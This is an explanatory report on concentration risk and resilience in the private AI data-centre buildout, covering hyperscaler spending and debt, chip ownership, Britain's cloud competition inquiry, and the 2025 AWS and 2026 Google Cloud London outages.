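# Large private investment in AI computing: concentration risk and resilience

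## What is being built, and what concentration and resilience mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips and the cooling and electrical equipment that keeps them working. Private companies pay for most of them. A few American technology firms do most of the spending, which passed $400 billion in 2025, and they borrow a growing share of the money. It is an open question whether this investment makes an economy more fragile or more resilient. It ties computing, electricity and capital to a small number of owners and lenders, whose problems could spread to the rest of the economy. It also adds capacity, brings in new suppliers and puts part of the risk on investors who can afford to lose money.

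### Who builds, who rents and who lends

Companies are building compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. People measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or, when discussing investment, the electrical power a site can draw. A large data center campus draws hundreds of megawatts (MW), and 1,000 MW is one gigawatt (GW).

Chipmakers such as Nvidia and Broadcom design the processors. Their biggest customers are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. The term usually means Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle, though forecasters' lists vary. Most hyperscalers rent out much of their capacity, but Meta mainly uses its own for advertising and AI products. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that rent out AI chips and usually borrow heavily to buy them. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop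 leading models and mostly rent the computing power they need.

Hyperscalers rent some of their data centres on long leases from the developers, property trusts and infrastructure funds that build them. Banks and bond investors supply debt, and so do private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly instead of through banks or public bond markets. Much of this debt is owed by special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that each own one project and borrow against it. Utilities supply the electricity and build the substations and lines. Governments issue permits, grant tax breaks, regulate the power grid and buy cloud services.

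Credit standing explains much of this arrangement. Lenders will finance a building for decades if a company with a strong credit rating has signed the lease. AI labs have mostly lacked that standing, so they rely on the hyperscalers' balance sheets for access to the infrastructure, as Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh points out in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). That paper is the main source for the buildout's total cost.

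The roles also overlap. Alphabet designs AI chips, uses them in its own data centres, sells them to outside customers, rents computing to other companies and trains models that compete with theirs. Listing each role as a separate actor therefore makes the sector look less concentrated than it is.

### What it costs

Van Nieuwerburgh uses a 200 MW campus as an example. About 167 MW of that reaches the computers, and cooling and other overheads take the rest. A current Nvidia rack, a cabinet holding 72 processors, draws roughly 142 kW, so the campus can power about 1,170 racks. The campus costs $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. About two-thirds of that, $5.6 billion, is for computing equipment. The building costs $2.2 billion and the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion. Running continuously, the campus would use as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households.

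Alphabet's accounts suggest a similar split, with most of the money going to shorter-lived equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking gear, which the company expects to use for six years, and 35% on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the big firms' spending, quotes these figures from the company's statement.

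Across the United States, Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete 183 GW by 2032 and a further 118 GW later. Investment over 2025–2032 would total about $10.3 trillion, or 3.63% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year, a larger share than in the railway, electrification or telecoms booms. About $7.5 trillion of this would be for the 183 GW, at $41 billion per gigawatt, and the rest includes early spending on the later projects.

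These projections are based on a pipeline of projects, not all of which are firm commitments. In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh projected $8.2 trillion and 2.8% of GDP, using announced and planned developments of up to 200 GW. At that time, the US had about 50 GW of data centres in operation and 36 GW under construction. The economy already relies on this spending, however. In the same draft, Van Nieuwerburgh attributes essentially all US GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 to AI infrastructure. That probably overstates the domestic effect, because many of the chips come from abroad and imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated, but it gives an idea of how much a sudden stop in spending might hurt the economy.

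### How fast the spending is growing

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The five hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow (the money their businesses bring in before any investment) for the first time.

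Investment forecasts for 2027 range from about $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion, and much of the difference comes from which companies they count. Fitzgerald adds up four firms' guidance for 2026 and thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) includes Oracle and SpaceX. The forecast by the research firm TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, leaves out SpaceX and adds four Chinese companies.

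| Forecast | Companies counted | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | The same four, Oracle, SpaceX | – | over $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

Forecasts have so far been too low. In November 2025, Chalfin and Pugh (2025), in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*, expected the top five firms to spend about $602 billion in 2026. Earlier in 2026, S&P Global expected the five hyperscalers to spend roughly $750 billion that year and to reach $1 trillion only by 2029, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. Within months, forecasts had brought that date forward by at least two years, though the addition of SpaceX accounts for some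 of the change. Higher equipment prices also account for part of the increase in TrendForce's figures, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), so not all of the extra spending buys more compute.

The research group Epoch AI compared the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure with their operating cash flow, using company filings up to early 2026. Expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by 23%. On those trends, expenditure would match cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, leaving no free cash flow (the cash that remains after investment). Free cash flow was negative for most of the group that quarter. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the companies' earnings, lists minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta. Microsoft's free cash flow was still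 positive, at $18.6 billion.

Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative sooner than Epoch AI's trend lines implied. One quarter can mislead, and Alphabet's included a $5.2 billion European fine and a build-up of chips for sale. Over twelve months, the four firms together still had about $62 billion of free cash flow by Fitzgerald's count, down from $209 billion a year earlier. A company can also have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because it pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI found all five hyperscalers profitable. S&P Global Ratings expects its six companies to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. They will have to cover the gap by using savings, borrowing or selling shares.

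Annual spending leaves out what the companies have promised to pay later. At the end of September 2026 Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few owners, places, suppliers or lenders account for most of a total. The spending is concentrated in a few companies. *The Price of Intelligence* (S&P Global, 2026) reports that the five hyperscalers accounted for 13% of capital expenditure by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and that analysts forecast 52% by 2028. In *AI Credit*, by the rating agency KBRA, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta account for around 89% of the $574 billion spent by seven companies, which include Nvidia and Broadcom.

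Such percentages depend on how many firms one chooses to add together. Competition authorities prefer the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which takes every firm's percentage share of a market, squares it and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Five firms with 20% each score 5 × 400 = 2,000, while five firms with shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5% score 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850. The extra 850 points come entirely from the firms' unequal size. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it, which is about three and a half for the unequal market. The U.S. Department of Justice generally treats a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated,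 so even a market of five equal firms counts as highly concentrated.

The index depends heavily on how one defines the market. If the four big spenders' guidance for 2026 were a market of its own, it would score about 2,570, but any four-firm market scores at least 2,500, so the figure mostly reflects the decision to count four firms. The index also does not capture links between markets. Five equal cloud companies score 2,000 whether they buy their chips from five suppliers or from one. With one supplier, the cloud market's score still looks tolerable, but the chip market scores 10,000 and a fault at the chipmaker affects all five companies.

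### Why one project can do both

Resilience is the ability of a system to absorb a shock, keep its essential functions and recover. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part spreads and disrupts the whole. Concentration alone does not determine either. A hyperscaler with large cash reserves and data centres on several continents may survive a fire or a bad year that would bankrupt a small company. Dozens of small companies offer little protection if they have all borrowed against the same chip model and its price falls.

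When a developer builds a new campus and rents it to a hyperscaler, the campus adds compute and gives customers of other clouds an alternative. If outside investors own it, they share any loss on the project with the hyperscaler. But the same campus may depend on one site, one grid connection, one supplier's chips and one tenant, and its owners may have borrowed most of the cost. According to a Columbia Business School summary of Van Nieuwerburgh's research, outside money makes huge amounts of capital available and also spreads AI-related risk through the financial system. Van Nieuwerburgh writes in the paper that these financing arrangements "transform rather than eliminate risk".

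AI investment has real resilience for now. S&P Global finds the concentration of investment unprecedented but does not see the financing weaknesses that made the dot-com boom of the late 1990s fragile. Its main worry is that companies will shift from spending cash to borrowing before the returns arrive.

### Small shocks and large ones

Economists worked out much of the relevant theory for banks after the 2008 crisis. In *Rethinking the financial network*, a 2009 Bank of England paper, Haldane described a financial system that had become both robust and fragile as it grew more complex and its members more alike. Two years later Haldane and the ecologist Robert May set out a simple model of how this happens.

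*Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, by Haldane and May, models banks that each hold loans to other banks, outside assets and their own capital. A shock destroys a fraction f of one bank's outside assets. If loans to other banks make up a share θ of its total assets, and capital equals a share γ, the bank fails when f(1 − θ) is greater than γ. Its z creditors then divide the loss, so the loss to each bank shrinks by a factor of about z with each wave. More links therefore make failure less likely to spread, but if it does spread, it takes down about z banks, then about z², so the extra links cause more banks to fail.

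*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proved a sharper version. For small shocks, the safest network is one in which every bank owes equal amounts to all the others, and the most fragile is a ring in which each bank owes all its debt to one neighbour. Beyond a certain size of shock, the dense network loses its advantage, and a network split into groups of banks, with hardly any debt between the groups, is safer.

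An example with invented numbers illustrates the switch. Ten lenders each have a cushion of $5 million, and each owes the others enough to pass on any loss it cannot absorb. One of them loses $18 million, uses up its cushion and passes on $13 million. In a ring, two more lenders fail before the next one absorbs what is left. If the first lender owes the other nine equally, each of them loses about $1.4 million and none of the nine fails. If the initial loss is $60 million instead, the nine have to share $55 million, about $6.1 million each, and all ten fail. If the ten had formed two separate groups of five, one group would have failed and the other would have lost nothing.

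Separation reduces the number of institutions that fail, but it leaves people outside the network with more of the loss. Ten cushions absorb $50 million of the $60 million loss, while five absorb only $25 million, so outsiders lose $35 million instead of $10 million. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, these outsiders are the creditors with first claim on a bank, such as depositors, employees and the tax authorities.

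The switch depends on debt, which borrowers repay in full until they run short of money, when all their lenders receive less at once. Leases, loans and guarantees behave this way, so the theory fits the financial side of the AI data-centre boom reasonably well. Supply chains can behave differently. Acemoglu and colleagues cite related work on production networks in which the number of links doesn't affect the risk of a large downturn, provided that effects pass along the chain in simple proportion. The risk depends instead on how unequal the links are, so the main concern is a supplier that everyone uses. Neither theory gives a dollar figure at which AI investment would switch from one condition to the other.

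Haldane and May add that even banks with no direct debts to one another can make the system riskier if they all hold the same assets, although spreading their money this way makes each bank safer. Suppose there are five banks and five unrelated kinds of asset, each with a 1% chance of collapsing far enough to sink a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 1% chance of failing, and the chance that all five fail together is one in ten billion. If every bank instead holds a fifth of each asset, its own chance of failing drops to about 26 in ten billion. But the banks are now identical, so that is also the chance that all five fail, about 26 times what it was before. Hyperscalers that buy similar chips and serve the same few AI labs are somewhat like these banks, although their risks were never unrelated.

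For a given project or company, asking what fails together, who bears the loss and what can replace the lost part is more useful than a concentration score alone. Two data centres with different owners can fail together if they depend on the same substation. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables several supposedly separate units. A company with $10 billion in cash can absorb a loss of that size more easily than a lender that has borrowed the money itself. Replacing lost capacity depends on time and on spare capacity, which is scarce at present. Microsoft spent less than it had planned in the third quarter of 2026 because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. A customer who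 lost a provider that autumn could not have counted on finding room at Microsoft.

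## Who owns and controls the computing power

A customer's ability to replace lost computing power depends on who owns the rest. A few American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and one company in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. The AI labs use a large share of the chips but own very few.

### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates how many AI chips each supplier has sold and divides them among buyers using company filings, analysts' research and press reports. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second with that of Nvidia's widely used H100. The seventh generation of Google's in-house chip, the TPU, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

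Suppliers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power by the end of 2025. The five hyperscalers held 71% of it, up from a 63% share in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google held about five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and Meta held a little over two million. Chinese companies combined held just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share has been falling.

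Ownership is only moderately concentrated by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Google's quarter contributes 625 points. However Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle divide their combined share of about 36%, the total is between 1,150 and 1,500, which the U.S. Department of Justice would call moderately concentrated. But the score is rising, and it is calculated as if the five companies were fully separate.

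"Ownership" is also a loose term here. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits some sites to a technology company even when outside investors own part of them through a special-purpose vehicle. It counts rented chips as the cloud company's and does not track where chips are. The Chinese figure therefore leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also leaves out smuggled chips, which are hard to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap with the American companies.

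### From public to private machines

Governments and universities used to own a much larger share of the most powerful AI computing clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) uses public information to cover about 500 clusters that began operating from 2019 onwards, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. It classes their owners as private, public or mixed, counting a private project as mixed if a government paid for more than a quarter of it. Companies' share of the total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%.

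The dataset from Pilz and colleagues covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Companies publish less about their machines than universities do, so it may understate the shift toward company ownership. A university that no longer owns a leading machine can still rent time on one through a cloud service. But it no longer controls the price or its priority, and it may be unable to get access at all when capacity is short.

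Private owners still control the largest clusters, but the company that owns a cluster is less and less likely to be the one training models on it. xAI built the Colossus data centres in Memphis for its own models, and they held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. SpaceX has since taken over xAI, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of the first Colossus site to Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic also uses a campus of similar size that Amazon built in Indiana, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's own Trainium chips.

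### Manufacturing and cloud services

Chip manufacturing is far more concentrated than ownership. Almost all AI computing power comes from chips made by one company in Taiwan, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Chip design is less concentrated, but Nvidia still supplied most of the AI compute at every hyperscaler except Google. The Chinese manufacturer Huawei is not yet a major alternative. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

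Most businesses rent general computing and never buy an AI chip. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google supply much of that computing, and they control 58% of the world's hyperscale data centre capacity, according to Synergy Research Group figures in Channel Dive. Fewer customers could now fall back on their own equipment. The share of data centre capacity on companies' own premises has fallen from 56% in 2018 to 32%, and CIO Dive reports a Synergy forecast of 19% by 2031.

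In Britain and the European Economic Area, AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure (processing, storage and networking) in 2024, and Google had 5–10%, according to *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. The two largest shares alone contribute at least 1,800 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, so the market is highly concentrated by the American standard. It is also more concentrated than the ownership of AI chips.

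### What the AI labs have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it.

| AI lab | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
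| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Some of the 20 million chips sold were still waiting for installation, so perhaps 16 million were running. The five labs would then have a little under 40% of the running chips. Much of the rest selects advertisements and posts for Google and Meta, or serves smaller AI companies and other cloud customers.

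The labs' share is likely to grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both labs grew at OpenAI's pace from a combined 20%, and the world's stock kept tripling each year, their share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. The five-year figure is not a realistic forecast, because the labs would have too little of other users' compute left to take over. Still, the direction has held so far. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was paying almost $10 billion a quarter for computing and related infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing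 by 4x per year*.

Concentration among the owners of computing power and concentration among its users create different risks. A lab that rents from one cloud provider depends on that provider, but if two labs rent most of the providers' capacity, the providers also depend on those labs.

### How size feeds on itself

A company that already owns a lot of compute can usually get more on better terms than a newcomer, partly because it can borrow at lower interest rates. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a $34.5 billion debt package that funds Google chips leased to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest protected portion but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not protect. On $10 billion of debt, that difference of 2.75 percentage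 points would come to $275 million a year. It overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the unprotected investors are also last in line for repayment, but it still shows how a strong balance sheet can lower borrowing costs.

Newcomers can borrow with the backing of an established company, but they pay for it. At Lake Mariner, a data centre site in New York State, Google guarantees part of the rent that supports the developer TeraWulf's debt, and it received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return. Even with this guarantee, TeraWulf pays 7.75% interest on the debt.

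Chips and power are harder to get for companies that start late. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers have accounted for about half of its data centre revenue. Nvidia therefore has good reason to prioritise them when chips are scarce, but it also has reason to help smaller buyers, since it would rather not depend on a few customers that are designing their own chips. Sites with a large grid connection, permits and equipment on order are also scarce, and whoever applied first has a head start of years. Hyperscalers do not always have that advantage: TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which are developing three of Anthropic's five new sites, started out as bitcoin miners and already had access to power.

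Long contracts keep capacity off the market. Anthropic's lease on the Google chips runs for five years. The first lease at Lake Mariner runs for ten years, with two possible five-year extensions. These contracts help create supply, because lenders are more willing to finance a new building that has one. But a company that enters the market next year will find much of the new capacity already taken. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

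Cloud customers rarely switch provider. The Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% of British customers do so in a year. A customer's software uses the provider's own databases, security settings and programming interfaces, and staff learn to work with them. Moving means rewriting some of the software, retraining staff and, until recently, paying a fee to take the data out. Larger customers often use more than one cloud but tend to keep most of their spending with one.

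### The British cloud inquiry

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well, and that AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. New competitors faced large upfront costs that they could not recover if they failed. Fees for moving data and technical differences between clouds kept customers from switching. The regulator also objected to Microsoft's software licences. For some products, AWS and Google paid Microsoft a higher wholesale price than Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers at retail.

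British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. The CMA calculated that they would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% above the level of a well-functioning market. It used the 5% only as an illustration, not as an estimate of the actual overcharge. It also found that some practices competitors had complained about were not harming competition, namely discounts for customers who commit to a level of spending and, for the time being, the free credits that big cloud providers offer.

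The inquiry provides limited evidence about AI computing. Only a small number of customers, mostly AI developers, rented AI chips, and the CMA did not regard those chips as a substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure. The CMA thought AI had not yet changed cloud competition much. It expected AI services to matter more to customers over time, and thought Microsoft, AWS and Google were much better placed to offer them than smaller cloud providers. It also judged that the hyperscalers' investment could both benefit customers and discourage potential rivals from entering the market.

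The inquiry group recommended investigating AWS and Microsoft for "strategic market status", a legal designation that lets the CMA impose binding rules on a company's conduct. The CMA's board did not follow that advice for cloud services and accepted voluntary steps instead in March 2026, as the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out. AWS and Microsoft agreed to drop data transfer fees for British customers who leave, for at least 180 days, and to lower fees for customers who use several clouds at once. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA noted that using several clouds could help customers keep working when one fails. But it had seen no material progress on Microsoft's licences, so in May it opened a strategic market status investigation into Microsoft's business software.

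Industry reactions were mixed. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* quotes Mark Boost, who runs the small British cloud company Civo, saying that voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact". *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October Microsoft and Amazon had connected their data centres to Google's and dropped the fees for leaving. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage user logins across clouds and to move systems between clouds. In November it began collecting evidence from developers on both problems (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

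The CMA has also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software and must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). It has not ruled out a full cloud investigation later. Lower fees remove the most visible obstacle to leaving a cloud provider, but much of the work of moving is technical, and the switching rate, at below 1%, could be much higher. AI may help, as the CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of moving software at least somewhat.

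### Whether the spending widens supply

The boom appears to be creating competitors. Neoclouds hardly mattered a few years ago. Holland reports that their revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was three times what it had been a year earlier, and that Synergy Research Group expected it to pass $23 billion for the year and reach almost $180 billion by 2030. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips also give buyers an alternative to Nvidia. At the end of 2025, TPUs alone accounted for almost four million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the world's total.

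The large AI labs now use several computing providers. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft, and has since signed with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic uses Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. When it needed capacity quickly, it rented an entire data centre from a competitor for up to $15 billion a year, possibly well above the normal price. Large, well-funded labs can evidently move between providers, which fewer than 1% of ordinary British cloud customers do in a year.

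Open-weight models are another way to avoid depending on one computing provider. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, whether on a company's own premises or at a small cloud provider. Epoch AI describes models such as DeepSeek's as not far behind the leading models in quality. A business that builds on an open-weight model can change its computing provider without changing its model, which a customer of a closed model cannot always do.

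Google and Amazon, which are already among the largest owners of compute, make the main American alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Their chips reduce Nvidia's hold on design but strengthen two of the biggest cloud companies. Epoch AI attributes Google's position as the largest owner to its TPUs, and Microsoft and Meta make far fewer chips of their own. All these designs, including Nvidia's, depend heavily on the same Taiwanese manufacturer. A buyer who splits an order between Nvidia and Google has some protection against a design fault or a price rise at one of them, but little against a stoppage at that manufacturer.

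Neoclouds depend on the hyperscalers as customers. Microsoft rents capacity from them and resells it to its own customers, and Meta has a large contract with CoreWeave. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) points out that large technology companies also hold growing, though not controlling, stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Users of open-weight models don't depend on a particular lab, but they still need chips, and the big clouds host many of these models.

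Anthropic's five new data centre sites have five developers, which makes them more resilient to local problems but hardly protects them against a fall in Anthropic's revenue. Separate project companies own the sites and have together borrowed $15.2 billion to provide 1.43 GW. If construction runs late at one site or its local grid has problems, the other four can carry on. But the neocloud Fluidstack rents all five, Anthropic is Fluidstack's customer, and Google supports the rent, so trouble at any of those three companies would affect every site.

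The spending widens the supply of computing power, mostly for large buyers. It protects them mainly against the failure of a single site or cloud, and much less against the failure of a manufacturer or of one of the few companies whose credit supports the newcomers.

### Power and oversight

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that when only a few vendors build AI, those vendors gain lasting economic and political influence, because governments come to rely on their services and they can spend their profits on lobbying. Schneier and Sanders have called for publicly developed AI as a counterweight.

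They assume that the leaders' position will last, that customers cannot easily leave, and that control of computing turns into influence over governments. The British evidence supports the first two assumptions fairly well. The CMA looked at capacity and new customers and concluded that the two leaders were likely to keep their positions. The evidence for political influence is thinner. Tech Policy Press reports that smaller cloud companies told the CMA the largest providers had unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants, but these are complaints from competitors. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, once ran Amazon's British business. He recused himself from the March 2026 decision, so the safeguard against a conflict of interest worked, but his appointment shows the close ties between the industry and its regulator.

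Other researchers see an advantage in having few owners. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are hard to hide, governments can deny people access to chips, officials can count chips, and only a few companies make them. On this view, a regulator can achieve a lot by supervising a few companies. Britain's CMA gave this view some support when it reasoned that measures aimed at just two companies would directly benefit most British cloud customers.

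Regulating AI through the owners of computing power requires a regulator with legal power over those owners and the will to use it, and owners who know what their customers are doing. Neither is certain. The five largest owners are all American, so other governments have less power over them, and Britain has so far settled for non-binding commitments on cloud services. The smuggling of chips into China suggests that people can evade controls even when the supply chain is concentrated.

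Outsiders can see large data centers but can't easily tell what happens inside them. Even Epoch AI, which studies this full time, has a 90% range of about one million to two and a half million H100-equivalents for the compute used by Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so its researchers must infer the totals from power capacity and spending. A government would have to pass a law or strike an agreement before it could demand these figures. It would have to do the same to learn how the labs use the compute, which matters more for safety than the number of chips.

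The two arguments also lead to different remedies. Dividing the compute among more owners would weaken each company's influence but give supervisors more companies to watch. Strict rules for large owners would be easier to enforce, but the cost of complying could keep smaller rivals out, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed controls could centralise power further. The CMA's cloud measures avoid this choice by leaving ownership unchanged and making it cheaper for customers to switch providers. Cheaper switching can put pressure on AWS and Microsoft only if other providers have spare capacity.

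## What happens when sites or suppliers fail

A customer that cannot easily change providers can still spread its work over several data centres. How much that helps depends on whether one data centre can fail without the others failing too.

### Three sites and one shared fault

Suppose a company runs a service from three sites, any one of which can carry the whole load, and each site is down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three are down together 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time. That is one part in a million, or about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose the sites share a piece of control software, and a fault in it takes down all three 0.1% of the time. If there are n sites, each is down a share p of the time for its own reasons, and the shared fault is present a share c of the time, the chance that all are down is

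P = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

For the three sites this comes to 0.001001, about one in a thousand, or almost nine hours a year. The shared fault makes a total outage a thousand times more likely, but raises the downtime of any single site from 1% to about 1.1%. A customer who checked each site's reliability separately would hardly notice the difference. Halving the time lost to the shared fault would halve the time that all the sites are down, while building a fourth site would barely change it.

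Cloud providers prepare for site failures by dividing each region, usually a metropolitan area, into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power, cooling and network connections. A customer whose systems run in two or three zones should be able to keep operating if one fails. This protection failed in different ways during outages in Virginia and London and drone strikes in the Gulf.

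### The AWS outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find its address through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), two programs keep DynamoDB's entries current. The first writes plans that list which machines should be in the directory. Three copies of the second, each in a different availability zone, apply the plans, so that updates continue if a zone fails.

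Late on 19 October, one of the three copies of the automation that managed DynamoDB's directory entry in Northern Virginia fell far behind. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied that plan, another copy had applied the newest one, which it overwrote. The other copy then ran a clean-up that deleted old plans, including the one now in use. This left the directory entry empty, and the automation could not repair it. Redundancy contributed to the failure, because the fault required two copies to be working at the same time.

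Engineers found the problem within 50 minutes and restored the directory after about two and a half hours. Knock-on failures lasted almost twelve hours more. The system that manages AWS's physical servers depends on DynamoDB to check each one every few minutes. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed registering again that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers limited incoming requests and restarted machines selectively. A backlog of network settings then left new virtual servers without proper connections, and automatic health checks took working capacity out of service.

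The outage affected far more than Amazon's direct customers. It took the messaging app Signal offline for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites the outage as a sign of how deeply British finance depends on a few suppliers.

Separation between regions mostly worked. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, and virtual servers already running in Virginia kept working. But for about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, an AWS data analysis service, could not run queries in any region because Redshift relied on a login service in Virginia. AWS also switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix it, because the defect was not limited to Virginia, though it caused a failure only there.

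### The London power failure of October 2026

A year later, a Google Cloud zone in London lost power even though it had two independent supply lines, backup generators and duplicate controllers to start them. Neiss (2026), in *Google Cloud: Steuerungsfehler legte Cloud-Zone lahm*, reconstructs the sequence from Google's investigation. After a load test on 14 October, staff opened a circuit breaker to disconnect supply line B for repairs, leaving line A to power all the critical equipment. On 20 October an underground cable on line A failed.

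The generators should have started, but they didn't because both controllers still detected voltage on line B. That voltage was on the far side of the open breaker and couldn't reach the data centre, but the controllers' logic ignored the breaker's position and treated the supply as healthy. The second controller gave no protection because it used the same logic as the first. According to Google Cloud (2026), the power failed at 6:53 a.m. and the outage began at 7:00, when the batteries ran out.

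Google restored power by 8:20, but many storage systems had to repair themselves after the sudden shutdown, and Google held back the services that relied on them. By 13:08, six hours and eight minutes after the outage began, 99.5% of the zone's virtual servers were ready for use.

Customers who had paid for several zones were not fully protected. Work moving out of the failed zone overloaded parts of the remaining zones, and some control requests failed because they depended on directories in the zone that was down. Google advised customers to move to another location if they could, but warned that they might not yet be able to create new workloads, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026).

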